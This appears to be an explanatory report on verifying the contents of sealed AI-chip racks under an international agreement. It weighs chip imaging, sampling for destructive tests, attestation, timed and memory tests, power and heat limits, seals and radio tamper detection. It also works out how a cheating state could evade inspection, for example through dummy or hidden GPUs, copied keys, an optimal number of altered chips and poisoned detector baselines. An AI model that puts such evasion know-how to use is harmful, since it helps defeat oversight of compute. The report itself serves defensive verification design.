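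An attacker could also leave the shape of every cell unchanged and alter only the dopants, the small amounts of other elements that control how silicon conducts electricity. Cankaya calls such changes nearly impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope. Dorschel and colleagues point out that special electron microscope techniques can make differences in dopants visible, but they expect getting good images across a whole chip to be costly and difficult. Finding nothing wrong with an ordinary electron microscope therefore does not rule out a change to the dopants.

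### X-rays that leave the chip whole

X-rays can show a chip's wiring in three dimensions without taking the chip apart layer by layer. The sharpest images come from synchrotrons, particle accelerators that produce very intense X-rays. In ptychography, a beam moves across the chip in small steps while a detector records how the X-rays scatter, and a computer reconstructs the image from the overlapping measurements. Holler and colleagues used ptychography to image a chip made with 22 nm technology at a resolution of 14.6 nm, according to *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging* (2022).

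Each image takes a great deal of data. *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023) describes an experiment at the Swiss Light Source on a chip made with 16 nm technology. The baseline image used 2,000 scans with 200 beam positions each, or 400,000 measurements. The image's smallest units were 27.2 nm across, although earlier work had reported a resolution of 19 nm. The depth of some layers remained ambiguous because the flat chip could not be imaged from every angle.

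Calling this method non-destructive can also be misleading, because engineers would have to remove a GPU from its package and grind away most of its silicon before imaging it this way. Even if the circuits survived, the GPU would probably not return to service. The experiment used 6.2-kiloelectronvolt X-rays, and silicon absorbs about two-thirds of those within roughly 30 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). Fewer than one in 10,000 would get through 300 micrometres of silicon, and a finished chip is often thicker than that.

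Laboratory X-ray machines are more convenient but show less detail. *Nanoscale Three-Dimensional Imaging of Integrated Circuits* (2022) describes a laboratory instrument that uses an electron microscope to create a tiny X-ray source micrometres from the chip. It imaged features 160 nm wide in six layers. *A tabletop x-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging* (2022) reports that replacing the instrument's 240 X-ray sensors with 1,000 made imaging at least four times as fast. The paper notes that the most advanced chips have features smaller than 10 nm, so the instrument would need to resolve details at least 16 times finer to show them.

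Since then, imaging speed has improved more than resolution. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) reports fast laboratory imaging of a chip, again with 160 nm features. Commercial machines typically resolve details of 300 nm to 1 micrometre. The paper says chip factories investigating a fault need results in about a day, but have no great option for fast, non-destructive, in-house imaging at resolutions finer than 500 nm. Chipmakers have strong commercial reasons to want such a machine, so the lack of one suggests that arms inspectors could not buy one off the shelf.

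### Infrared light through the back

Silicon is transparent to infrared light with a wavelength above about 1.1 micrometres. In many large processors, the back of the chip faces the cooler, so engineers could photograph the circuits through the silicon after removing the cooler and any metal lid. The process would not destroy the GPU, and taking an image would be quick.

Wavelength limits the detail in an infrared image. With an ordinary lens, infrared light can separate features only if they are at least roughly half a micrometre apart. Nvidia's GPU has 208 billion transistors, or about 130 in each square micrometre, so even the smallest visible spot would contain dozens of them. An infrared image could show that a GPU was the wrong model or that a large block of its circuits was missing or different, but not that a single cell had been altered. Infrared imaging would also be a poor way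 to check the stacks of memory chips beside the GPU, because the chips in a stack hide one another.

The table compares the methods.

| Method | Detail it can show | Area and effort in the examples | Could the chip go back into use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscope, from the back | Individual cells down to 28 nm technology, except look-alikes | 1 to 2 mm² in 23 to 53 hours | No |
| Synchrotron ptychography | 14.6 to 19 nm | 400,000 measurements for one baseline image | Unlikely, if the silicon must be thinned |
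| Experimental laboratory X-ray | 160 nm features | Six layers of a chip | Unlikely for a packaged GPU |
| Commercial X-ray tomography | 300 nm to 1 micrometre | Available in-house | Yes, if it can image the chip in its package |
| Infrared photograph | About half a micrometre | A whole chip, in a set of photographs | Yes |

### Can anyone clear an advanced chip without destroying it?

Harack and colleagues say no known non-destructive technique can image all of the tens of billions of transistors beneath dozens of layers in a leading-edge chip. *An Ultra-Compact X-Ray Free-Electron Laser* (2020) had already said that chips were too small and complex to image whole without damage, but described ptychography as promising.

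Newer work supports the claim. Dorschel and colleagues wrote in 2026 that non-destructive methods either needed a synchrotron or could not show enough detail. The best resolution in these examples, 14.6 nm, would still blur the smallest features of an advanced chip. Imaging would also have to be faster, since covering 1,600 square millimetres in 30 days would require imaging more than 600 square micrometres every second without a break. Even a perfect three-dimensional picture of the wiring might not show a change in the dopants.

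The claim is about the whole of an advanced chip. Non-destructive images are still useful, since an infrared photograph can expose a substituted model and an X-ray can reveal an extra chip in the package. Harack and colleagues accept that engineers can reliably image simple, older chips with much larger features, and they suggest that researchers work out where the practical limit lies. The study by Puschner and colleagues helps with that question, though it tested methods that destroy the chip. Its results were good down to 40 nm and noticeably worse at 28 nm.

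### The secret needed for comparison

Engineers can find a change only if they know what the chip should look like. Puschner and colleagues had the original designs because a team member had drawn them, but they published only reduced versions of the files, with the manufacturers' cell libraries anonymized. The full design of a leading AI chip would be a trade secret.

The hardware verification facility could hold the design on a computer that both sides guard and let software report only the mismatches. But with hundreds of false alarms per square millimetre, people would have to look at many small pieces of the design to decide which mismatches were real. The inspectors might learn a lot from those pieces, or invent mismatches to see more.

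Without the design file, engineers could compare several chips of the same model. This could expose a chip that someone had altered individually, but not a trojan present in every chip. Even comparing a chip with its design file wouldn't expose a backdoor that the designer had put in the design. Both trojan studies assume that the finished design is trustworthy and that someone changes it on the way to the factory or during production.

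### How many chips to destroy

If only destructive methods can examine a GPU closely, the engineers can test a sample and draw inferences about the rest. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) gives a formula for the sample size. Shavit needed it mainly for a scheme in which chips would occasionally save snapshots of the models they were training and inspectors would check some of them, but the same mathematics applies to detecting altered chips.

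Suppose that a fraction *f* of a large stock is altered. Each randomly chosen chip has a probability 1 − *f* of being clean, so all *n* chips in a sample are clean with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For the sample to include an altered chip with probability *p*, it must contain at least

*n* = log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *f*)

chips. If 1 percent are altered and the Verifier wants a 95 percent chance of finding one, *n* is log(0.05) / log(0.99), which rounds up to 299. The size of the stock hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 299 chips are enough for a stock of 100,000 or 10 million. If only 0.1 percent are altered, the sample has to grow to 2,995.

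Sampling works much less well for a single rack. If one of its 72 GPUs is altered, the chance of finding it equals the share of GPUs that the engineers examine. For a 95 percent chance, they must examine 69, which would leave three working GPUs.

The parties could avoid destroying the rack by starting with a larger pool. Suppose the Prover delivers 720 GPUs. The parties jointly draw 72 at random for the container and another 72 to be destroyed, and the other 576 stay out of the container. Assume for now that every destructive test is perfect. A cheater who alters *k* chips succeeds if at least one of them is in the container and none is destroyed.

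Each altered chip has a 90 percent chance of avoiding destruction, so all of them avoid it with a probability of about 0.9ᵏ. That includes the cases in which none of them reaches the container either. Each has an 80 percent chance of avoiding both groups, so those cases have a probability of about 0.8ᵏ. The cheater's chance of success is therefore about

0.9ᵏ − 0.8ᵏ.

This is an approximation because it treats the altered chips as independent, although each chip that takes a place in the container leaves one fewer place for the next. With 720 chips and only a few altered, this makes very little difference.

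The cheater does best by altering six chips, which gives about a 27 percent chance of success. Altering fewer makes it less likely that one reaches the container, while altering more makes it more likely that the engineers find one. If the engineers destroy 360 chips instead of 72, the chance of success with k altered chips becomes 0.5ᵏ − 0.4ᵏ, which is highest, at 10 percent, when the cheater alters one chip.

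Tests on real chips will not be perfect, so the last two columns of the table assume that each test of an altered chip has an independent 50 percent chance of finding the change.

| Altered chips in the pool of 720 | Destroy 72, perfect tests | Destroy 360, perfect tests | Destroy 72, tests find half | Destroy 360, tests find half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 17% | 9% | 18% | 14% |
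| 3 | 22% | 6% | 24% | 15% |
| 6 | 27% | 1% | 36% | 10% |
| 12 | 21% | Under 0.1% | 40% | 3% |
| 24 | 8% | Under 0.1% | 27% | 0.1% |

The first row is the same in every column. The container takes a tenth of the pool, so a single altered chip has a 10 percent chance of going into it. Destroying more of the other chips or using better tests can't change that chance. Only a larger pool can lower it, and with 7,200 chips it would be 1 percent.

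Destroying more chips makes the cheater more likely to be caught. With one altered chip and perfect tests, the engineers find it 10 percent of the time if they destroy 72 chips and 50 percent of the time if they destroy 360. The difference matters if a cheater who goes unnoticed can try again with the next pool. If the engineers destroy 72 chips, success and capture are equally likely in each attempt, so a cheater who keeps trying has a 50 percent chance of succeeding before being caught. If they destroy 360, capture is five times as likely as success, and the cheater's chance falls to one in six.

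If the 576 leftover chips go into eight other containers, any altered chip among them goes in too. If one of the 720 chips is altered and 72 are destroyed in testing, there is a 90 percent chance that the altered chip ends up in one of the nine containers. Sampling protects an entire fleet only against a cheater who needs to alter many chips. If 72 of the 720 were altered, a perfect test of 72 random chips would miss them all about once in 3,000 times.

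The money and time the tests require are a bigger problem. If a rack costs $3 million and most of that is for GPUs, destroying 360 GPUs to equip one rack could waste up to $15 million. At the microscope speed Puschner and colleagues achieved on the 28 nm chip, completely photographing even 72 GPUs would take nearly 500 years of microscope time. The engineers could instead photograph one square millimetre of each GPU, but that would have only a 1 in 1,600 chance of including a change at a random spot. An attacker who used look-alike cells might escape even a complete search. The detection rate for every GPU could then be close to zero, and destroying more of them would barely improve the chance of detection.

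Imaging is much more practical for a small chip made with older technology, such as the controller for a tamper sensor. Puschner and colleagues needed 53 hours to photograph about one square millimetre of the 40 nm chip. Suppose the two sides jointly design a controller of that size, leave out the cells that look alike and order 100 copies. They install one at random, destroy 50 in testing and keep the other 49 as spares. If the tests catch every alteration, a cheater who has altered one copy has a 1 percent chance of getting it into the container, and altering more copies does not improve the odds. With ten microscopes, the engineers could photograph all 50 in about 11 days.

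## What the hardware can show when it is switched on

The engineers can switch a GPU on and test it without damaging it, whereas photographing every transistor would leave it unusable. They can check its identity electronically, time it on a calculation, fill its memory, and measure the electricity use and heat output of the rack around it. Most of these tests show that declared equipment is present, which would catch a Prover that fills the container with dummies while using its real chips elsewhere. Only the power and heat measurements put any limit on what else might be inside.

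### How a chip proves its identity

Remote attestation starts at the factory. Gloria Z (2026) explains in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that the maker fuses a unique secret key into each chip. (TEEs, or trusted execution environments, are protected areas inside a processor.) The maker also signs a certificate, a short file stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip. Another certificate authenticates the key that signed the first, and so on up to a master key. For the devices in Nvidia's GB200 rack, the chain ends at a certificate authority that Nvidia runs itself.

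When the chip starts, it records which firmware it loads. Before each piece of firmware runs, the chip calculates a hash of it and mixes that hash into a running value in a protected register. If *m* is the running value, *c* is the next piece and *H* is the hash function, the new value is

*m*′ = *H*(*m* ‖ *H*(*c*)),

where ‖ means joining two numbers end to end. Each value depends on everything before it, so malicious firmware cannot erase its own trace by loading approved firmware afterwards. Engineers call these values measurements.

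The Verifier then sends the chip a nonce, which is a new random number. The chip signs the nonce together with its measurements and returns the result. Without the nonce, the Prover could record a good reply and replay it later. Nvidia's system uses a 256-bit nonce, which the Prover can't realistically guess in advance. In one of Nvidia's commands the nonce is optional, and the rack's management computer supplies one if the user doesn't. The Verifier should always send its own nonce, because the Prover might have tampered with that computer.

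Finally, the Verifier checks the signature, the nonce and the chain of certificates, and confirms that the maker has not revoked any of the certificates. It also compares the measurements with reference values, the hashes the maker has published for approved firmware. Nvidia runs online services that supply the reference values, report revoked certificates and can carry out the whole check. Two governments would probably prefer to download the values and run the check on their own computers, so that no result depended on a live answer from an American company.

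Attestation is different from secure boot, in which a chip refuses to run firmware that its maker has not signed. Ruiloba Portilla (2025) points out in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* that attestation needs a secret key that nobody can copy, whereas a public key is enough for secure boot as long as nobody can overwrite it.

Attestation would have exposed the dummy servers that prosecutors describe in the Super Micro case, because a non-working replica can't sign a new random number. A replica could still pass if it contained a small transmitter that forwarded the number to a real GPU in another building and returned the signed reply. The engineers at the hardware verification facility could prevent this by disconnecting every outside line and testing the rack in a room that blocks radio signals.

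### From one chip to a rack

The devices in a server come from many makers, so they need a common protocol for these exchanges. The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) is an industry standard that defines the messages one device uses to request another's certificates, send it a nonce and collect its signed measurements.

According to ACM Queue, Nvidia's H100 GPU measures its firmware as it starts, opens an SPDM session with driver software in a protected area of the server's main processor, and then produces a signed report. Intel (2026) offers a service that checks the protected area and the GPUs in a single procedure. The service supports the H100 and the newer B200.

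For servers with eight H100 or H200 GPUs, Nvidia has a mode in which attestation covers all eight GPUs and the four switches between them. This mode leaves the links between the GPUs unencrypted to make the server faster, so the Prover would want to be sure that no inspector had attached a recorder to them.

The GB200 rack has many more devices to check. In each switch tray, five devices reply over SPDM: the management controller, the tray's processor, a programmable chip and the two GPU switch chips. A separate security chip, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), signs measurements of the software that starts the tray's operating system. The engineers have to collect the TPM's report through a different network port from the SPDM reports, and both ports require a login. Nine switch trays would produce 45 SPDM reports and 9 TPM reports. If each of the 72 GPUs also replied separately, the engineers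 would have 126 reports to check, not counting any from the processors, network adapters and controllers in the compute trays.

Software can check 126 signatures in well under a second. Assembling the right reference values takes more work, because each device has its own firmware and each update changes the correct values. In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne (2025) described the available tools as a patchwork. He proposed extending them to a whole data center and adding tamper-evident cameras and access controls that outsiders could verify, but said this would need research and precise standards.

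### Checking a machine against its maker's records

Attestation identifies devices one at a time, whereas a platform certificate describes the whole machine. The manufacturer lists the parts it installed, signs the list and links it to the TPM in that machine, so nobody can pass it off as another machine's. When the machine arrives, the buyer's software reads the parts' identities and compares them with the list.

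Diamond, Grayson and colleagues (2022) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) demonstrated this kind of check with commercial hardware in *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices*. Dell, HP, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Intel and Seagate took part, as did the US National Security Agency, which contributed software. The team began with laptops, then moved on to servers and disk drives.

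The guide's demonstration covered three situations. In the first, manufacturers created the records that buyers would later check. In the second, a buyer compared newly delivered machines with those records. In the third, the buyer kept checking machines already in use. This part included a security alert on an administrator's dashboard and the steps to resolve it. The guide has diagrams of the delivery check for laptops and servers, but its diagrams of checks during use cover only laptops.

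The project was a demonstration with manufacturers that wanted it to work. It shows that a buyer can automate the comparison, but not how often the comparison would catch a state that had altered a machine. Diamond and colleagues describe some of the software as proof-of-concept and warn users to expect gaps. Neither Nvidia nor AMD took part, and the equipment included no rack of AI chips. The method also depends on manufacturers storing accurate information in each device. It can compare only parts that the software can read, so a recorder that gives the software no identity would not appear in the comparison.

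A chip registry would extend the records beyond the factory. It would list each AI chip's identity and owner, and perhaps whether the chip was in use, in a sealed container or destroyed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests using unique chip identifiers and a count to confirm that the right chips are in a data center. Ruiloba Portilla describes using inspections, cameras and hard-to-copy identifiers to track random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. He notes that this would be difficult for existing chips, whose earlier movements nobody recorded, and that following millions of chips would be a large task.

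In a joint inventory, the registry would mainly prevent double counting. If the Prover presented a GPU that the registry already listed in another sealed container, the engineers would know that one of the two records was wrong. The registry wouldn't need to show where either container was. It would still miss any unregistered chip.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A rack can return 126 valid attestation reports and still contain a 127th device that never replies. The Verifier can't rule this out by requesting a full device list from the rack, because the list comes from a management controller that detects only equipment connected to it in the expected way. Attestation can therefore support the claimed identity of each declared GPU, but not the claim that the rack contains no other devices.

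Even a genuine GPU with approved firmware may do more than its report covers. Gloria Z explains that a machine could run one protected program that obeys the rules and start a second one beside it. Because the programs are isolated from each other, the first one's report would be accurate but would omit the second. She considers a data center with 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the operator diverted 1 percent of that capacity, it would reach 10²⁴ operations, a strict limit in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in roughly 100 days. At the same speed, 1 percent of a single 72-GPU rack would take about 44 years, so the problem is serious for a large fleet of containers but minor for one.

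The reports are also only as trustworthy as the company that issued the keys. Gloria Z notes that anyone who can get a false key certified could produce valid reports without having a chip. The United States might accept Nvidia's certificates when it inspects a Chinese container, but China would have more reason to doubt them when it inspects an American one, since the US government could press Nvidia to certify chips that didn't exist. Outsiders can't easily study the design either. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) examined Nvidia's protected mode independently in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, but they had to reverse-engineer parts of it. A matching hash shows that the firmware is the version Nvidia published, which would do little to reassure a government that suspects the published version.

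Some of this dependence could shrink over time. Gloria Z points to projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, which publish designs for the security-critical part of a chip. She also mentions identities based on tiny accidental differences between chips, so the maker would not need to install a key. Neither would help much with a rack that already exists. For a new gateway, the two sides could generate an additional key together in the facility, so that a forger would have to obtain both keys.

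Researchers with physical access to the hardware have defeated some current attestation systems. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues report in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) that Nvidia considers advanced physical attacks outside the scope of its protection. That position is common in the industry. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), designers built these systems mainly to stop hostile software, and recent versions have given up some physical protection for speed. Makers rely on cloud companies to guard the buildings. That may suit a bank that rents GPUs, but the party guarding the sealed container is the Prover, whom the Verifier is worried about.

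### Timed calculations

If a GPU can't be trusted to identify itself, a verifier can still give it a job that only a fast processor could finish in time. Monfared and colleagues tested this on two Nvidia GPUs, the older T4 and the H100, without using stored keys. In one test, the GPU tries numbers until it finds one whose hash falls below a target. In another, it squares a very large number repeatedly, which no one can speed up by splitting the steps among processors. In a third, it multiplies large matrices (tables of numbers), which is also most of the work of running an AI model.

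The matrix test is useful because checking an answer takes far less work than producing it. Suppose the GPU claims that *C* is the product of the matrices *A* and *B*. The Verifier picks a random list *r* of zeros and ones and checks whether

*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*.

If the matrix product *C* is wrong, each round of the check has at least a 1 in 2 chance of exposing the error. Monfared and colleagues use five rounds, so a wrong answer has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing. Their matrices have 32,768 rows and columns, so one multiplication takes about 70 trillion operations, while the five checks take about 32 billion, roughly 2,000 times fewer. GPUs round their results, so the Verifier has to allow for small differences.

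Running AI models on the same GPU during the tests delayed the answers, and larger models delayed them more. The researchers reported no thresholds or error rates, so the results don't show how often the tests would raise a false alarm or miss a cheater.

If the rack returns correct answers quickly, it must contain at least enough hardware to do the work, provided no outside machine helped. The test can't rule out extra capacity, because hidden processors that sit idle during it don't affect the answers or the timing. The Prover could also install a newer GPU and slow it down to match the declared model.

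Small rounding differences might help with the slowed-down GPU. Monfared and colleagues cite research showing that each GPU model rounds long calculations in a slightly different, recognizable pattern. All GPUs of the same model share the pattern, so it can't identify an individual one. The researchers do not consider it secure proof, and two closely related models might also be hard to tell apart.

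### Filling the memory

The fourth test by Monfared and colleagues fills a GPU's memory with random data. Because the data have no pattern, the GPU can't store them in compressed form. At an unpredictable moment, the tester sends a new random number and asks for a hash that depends on both that number and the stored data. A GPU with the data in its own memory can reply quickly. If the data are somewhere else, they have to travel over a slower connection first. The extra delay is roughly

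delay = amount of missing data / speed of the connection.

The researchers used a 60-gigabyte block of data on an H100. Moving the block from the GPU's memory to the server's main memory delayed the reply by more than 350 milliseconds, so the two locations were easy to tell apart in 550 measurements. When they loaded an AI model too large to fit beside the block, part of the data spilled out of the GPU's memory and slowed the reply. Common versions of the H100 have about 80 gigabytes of memory, so an inventory test would have to fill more of it than this one did.

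The test gives a lower limit on memory, because the GPU must have at least enough to hold the data. If the engineers have already confirmed how much memory the GPU has, filling it also leaves no room for another model while the test runs. But a GPU with more memory than declared would also pass, and so would a rack with an idle GPU behind a panel, since nobody would have sent that GPU any data to store.

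The engineers would have to fill all the memory in the rack at once, including the memory attached to the general-purpose processors. Otherwise, a dummy could keep its share of the data in unfilled memory elsewhere in the rack, such as a neighbouring GPU's, and the fast links inside the rack might hide the delay. The data must also be truly random. If a short program could regenerate them, the Prover might store the program instead and recreate the data when the question arrived.

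### Power and heat

A hidden processor that stays silent during the other tests still uses electricity if it is running. A power meter can be more precise in the facility than in an ordinary data center, because the engineers choose the program and can run it again. A simple version of the upper limit is

hidden power ≤ (measured power + meter error) − (least power the declared parts could be using).

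For the 120-kilowatt rack, suppose the meter is accurate to 0.5 percent and the declared parts might use as much as 2 percent less power than expected. The limit is (120 + 0.6) − 117.6, or 3 kilowatts, which is enough for three hidden GPUs at a kilowatt each. If the engineers first ran the same program on a rack they had fully examined, they might know the declared parts' power to within 0.5 percent. The limit would then fall to 1.2 kilowatts, enough for one GPU.

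*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) derives a more careful limit of this kind. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports that this limit becomes much tighter when the Verifier can re-run the declared work.

Power readings depend on the identity checks because a newer GPU might do the declared work with less electricity, and the Prover could use the savings to run something else. The pattern of the readings also doesn't show what is drawing the power. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), by the same three researchers, simulated five kinds of load that used power in a training-like rhythm without training a model. All three of the paper's detection rules misclassified each kind as training at least 97 percent of the time. A dummy GPU containing a programmable heater might produce similarly misleading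 readings, though it would fail the timed calculation.

Heat provides a second measurement. Almost all the electricity that enters a rack leaves it as heat, so the heat output should match the electrical input once temperatures have settled. If it doesn't, something inside may be drawing on a hidden battery, which a meter on the supply cable would miss. If 2 kilograms of water flow through the rack every second, carrying away 120 kilowatts would warm the water by about 14 degrees Celsius, and an error of a tenth of a degree in measuring that rise would hide about 0.8 kilowatts. The engineers would also need to measure the heat that leaves through the air, so the heat reading will probably be less accurate than the electrical one.

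Kimpson's experiment shows that a detector monitoring a chip's electric current can miss training if its baseline data includes some training. He clamped a current sensor to the supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, inference, training and other work. A detector trained only on permitted work flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second periods that contained training, even when he disguised the training in five ways. The detector also needed a separate set of 340 periods of permitted work to decide what counted as unusual. When Kimpson added 18 periods of training to that set, the detector missed the best-hidden training every time and raised no alarm on permitted work.

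The test concerned one GPU's workload, not a rack's contents, and the cheating did not adapt to the detector. Still, the engineers could make the same mistake if a hidden processor is running while they record a rack's "normal" power use, because the baseline would then include that processor's power. They should take the baseline from a rack whose parts they have opened and examined.

Kimpson recommends testing a monitor with known violations that closely resemble the hidden ones. His corrupted detector still caught over 99 percent of undisguised training, so an easy test would have made it seem reliable. A blind trial of the rack's power meter should therefore use one extra GPU as the test violation, since detecting a ten-kilowatt heater would prove very little. Testers would also have to meter every power line, since Kimpson's sensor missed the current the GPU drew through its slot on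 the circuit board.

None of this detects hardware that is off. A GPU with no power adds nothing to the meter reading and produces no heat, even if it could be switched on a week later. Measuring power and heat therefore gives an upper limit on the capacity running during the test, but not on the total capacity inside. Hardware on standby is a little easier to find, because the engineers could shut down every declared part and use a more sensitive meter to look for anything still drawing a few watts.

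### Testing the 72-GPU rack

Suppose the Prover declares a GB200 rack with 72 GPUs, each with 180 gigabytes of memory. The memory figure and the speeds in this example are assumptions. After disconnecting all outside lines, the engineers first collect the 126 reports. Every GPU replies, but the Verifier doesn't fully trust the keys, so the engineers go on to the other tests.

Inspectors can check for dummy GPUs by giving each of the 72 GPUs in a rack a minute's worth of matrix multiplication. If one is a dummy, the other 71 could share its work over the rack's internal links and finish in 60.8 seconds instead of 60. Ordinary variation between GPUs could hide that 1.4 percent difference. A dummy is much easier to spot when inspectors test one compute tray at a time, with the others disconnected, because each tray holds four GPUs and three of them would need 80 seconds to do the work of four.

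Hash puzzles would be a poor choice for the whole-rack test, because the time to solve one depends on luck. The average solving time over *n* puzzles is uncertain by about 1/√*n*, or 3 percent after 1,000 puzzles. The engineers would need about 40,000 puzzles to measure the average to within half a percent.

For the memory test, the engineers load 12,960 gigabytes of random data, 180 for each of the 72 GPUs. This takes a little over four minutes over one link that carries 50 gigabytes a second. If a dummy GPU had to fetch its 180 gigabytes from outside over a similar link, its reply would arrive about 3.6 seconds late. The engineers then run all 72 GPUs at full load and compare the rack's power and heat with the baseline.

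If everything matches, the rack has at least the computing capacity of 72 declared GPUs, and at most one extra one-kilowatt GPU was running during the test. The table shows which false declarations each test would probably expose. Every row except the last assumes that the Prover has not copied any keys.

| What the Prover has done | Attestation | Timed calculation | Memory test | Power and heat |
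|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installed a dummy GPU | Yes | Yes, one tray at a time | Yes | Not if it contains a heater |
| Installed an older, slower GPU | Yes | Yes | If it has less memory | Perhaps |
| Installed a newer, faster GPU | Yes | Not if the Prover slows it down | No | Perhaps |
| Changed a device's firmware | If the device measures that firmware | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Hidden three extra GPUs that are running | No | No | No | Yes |
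| Hidden an extra GPU that is off | No | No | No | No |
| Hidden a small radio | No | No | No | No |
| Put a hardware trojan in a genuine GPU | No | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Copied a genuine GPU's secret key | No | No | No | No |

The engineers are more likely to find the switched-off GPU by looking for its connections. It needs electricity and a route for data to do anything useful, so they could check that every branch of the rack's power bar and every cable leads to a part on the agreed list. That wouldn't find a processor inside a power supply, because the processor would already have electricity and could send data over the power line or by radio.

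## Sealing the enclosure so that the inventory stays true

The signed inventory describes the container when it closes. After that, the Prover is alone with the container, perhaps for years, and could try to open it, swap a tray and close it again. To detect this, the engineers record features of the closed container that nobody could restore after a break-in, and the Verifier later checks whether those features have changed.

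### What the engineers record before departure

| Record | What a mismatch would suggest | When the Verifier can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of seals and of glitter in adhesive over the joints | Someone broke or replaced a seal | When the container returns |
| Electrical properties of a protective cover | Someone cut or drilled the cover | Indirectly, whenever the device under it signs a message |
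| Radio response of the interior | Something moved, entered or left | Remotely, many times a day |
| First signed reply from each device | A device has lost power or its key | Remotely, every few seconds |

The glitter settles at random, so someone who cut through it could not put every flake back in place. But the Verifier can't compare the photographs until the container comes back. If the Prover broke in during the first week and the container came back after a year, the Verifier would discover the break-in about 51 weeks after it happened.

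Experts do not consider seals sufficient on their own. Petrie and Aarne (2025) mention in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that some Cold War seals can apparently be broken, and Cankaya does not rely on seals as the only defence against tampering. The remote checks therefore have to provide most of the assurance that the inventory is still accurate.

### Covers that produce a key

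A protective cover can supply a secret key that no memory chip stores. Manufacturing leaves tiny random differences in every object, and a physical unclonable function (PUF) is a device that turns such differences into a reproducible number. In one design, a mesh of fine conductors runs through the cover. When the device underneath starts, it measures the mesh and calculates a key that unlocks its software and its other keys. If someone has drilled through the mesh, the measurements differ, so the device calculates the wrong key and the contents stay locked.

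This protects the device even when it has no power, because damage done while it is off makes the next startup fail. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how the same circuits can switch to monitoring the cover after startup, and delete the key and any unlocked data if they detect tampering.

Petrie and Aarne note that calculating the key might take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks without additional sensors. They also note that the key travels through wires inside the device, where an attacker might read it with microscopic probes or a laser. As of April 2025, only four devices had the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken them, but Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures.

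The heat from AI chips, up to 1,200 watts each, makes them harder to cover. Petrie and Aarne suggest keeping coolant in a closed loop inside the enclosure and passing only the heat through an exchanger at the boundary. Covering just the gateway and the tamper monitor would be easier, since they produce much less heat, and they supply the evidence the Verifier most needs to trust.

### Radio waves inside a running server

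Covers are hard to extend from a circuit board to a whole machine, according to *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021), which uses radio waves instead. Inside a metal case, radio waves bounce off every surface, so the signal that reaches a receiver depends on everything in the case. A monitor can measure the signal when the case closes and compare later measurements with that reference.

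The researchers put two antennas in an ordinary Dell server and drilled a grid of holes in its lid. A robot lowered a needle 1 millimetre thick to a depth of 40 millimetres through each of 117 holes, imitating an attacker trying to tap a circuit. The test ran for ten days while the processors alternated between idling and full load about every three hours. Before the test, they took 300 normal measurements and discarded the 30 percent of radio frequencies that fluctuated most.

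With laboratory equipment, the system detected the needle at 114 to 116 of the 117 holes (97 to 99 percent), with no false alarms. With radio chips costing less than $5 each, it detected the needle at 90 to 108 holes (77 to 92 percent).

There were no false alarms because Staat and colleagues set the alarm threshold so that none of the normal readings in the experiment would cross it. A real monitor would need a threshold chosen in advance. The detection rate also applies only to the part of the server that the antennas covered well. If every needle outside that area had gone undetected, the rate across all 170 holes that the needle fitted through would have been about two-thirds. More antennas could improve coverage, but the system would still be weak close to the walls of the case.

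Ten days is also too short to measure rare errors. Each reading averaged ten measurements of a quarter of a second, so a monitor could take 12.6 million readings a year. If one in a million crossed the threshold by chance, a single server would give an honest Prover about 13 false alarms a year. Requiring several bad readings in a row would remove isolated glitches, but not a disturbance that lasts for hours. In the experiment, normal readings rose and fell with the server's load, which changed the processor temperature by more than 20 degrees Celsius.

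A swapped tray is much bigger than the needle used in this test, and opening the lid disturbed the signal more than a needle did. A monitor that only had to detect such large changes could use a higher threshold and raise fewer false alarms.

### What a fan does to the readings

In *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of a single fan. They used a desktop computer, a needle 0.3 millimetres thick and 250 holes. They also narrowed the radio band from 7,000 megahertz to 20 megahertz, because regulations could forbid the wider one.

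The researchers added a panel with 64 small reflectors inside the case. Switching a reflector changes how it reflects radio waves, so they could search for a combination that made the signal less sensitive to the fan. They compared this combination with the average of 50 random ones.

| Panel | Fan | Alarm threshold | False alarms | Needles missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Off | Set with fan off | 0% | 24% |
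| Random | On | Set with fan off | 83% | 7% |
| Random | On | Set with fan on | 0% | 77% |
| Tuned | Off | Set with fan off | 0% | 25% |
| Tuned | On | Set with fan off | 2.4% | 20% |
| Tuned | On | Set with fan on | 0% | 23% |

With random settings, the Verifier would have to choose between constant false alarms and missing three needles in four. Tuning solved most of the problem for this fan. Even so, at one reading a minute, a 2.4 percent false-alarm rate would mean about 12,600 false alarms a year, so the threshold would have to allow for the fan from the start. An AI rack also has many fans, plus pumps and moving coolant, and tuning might not work as well for all of them together.

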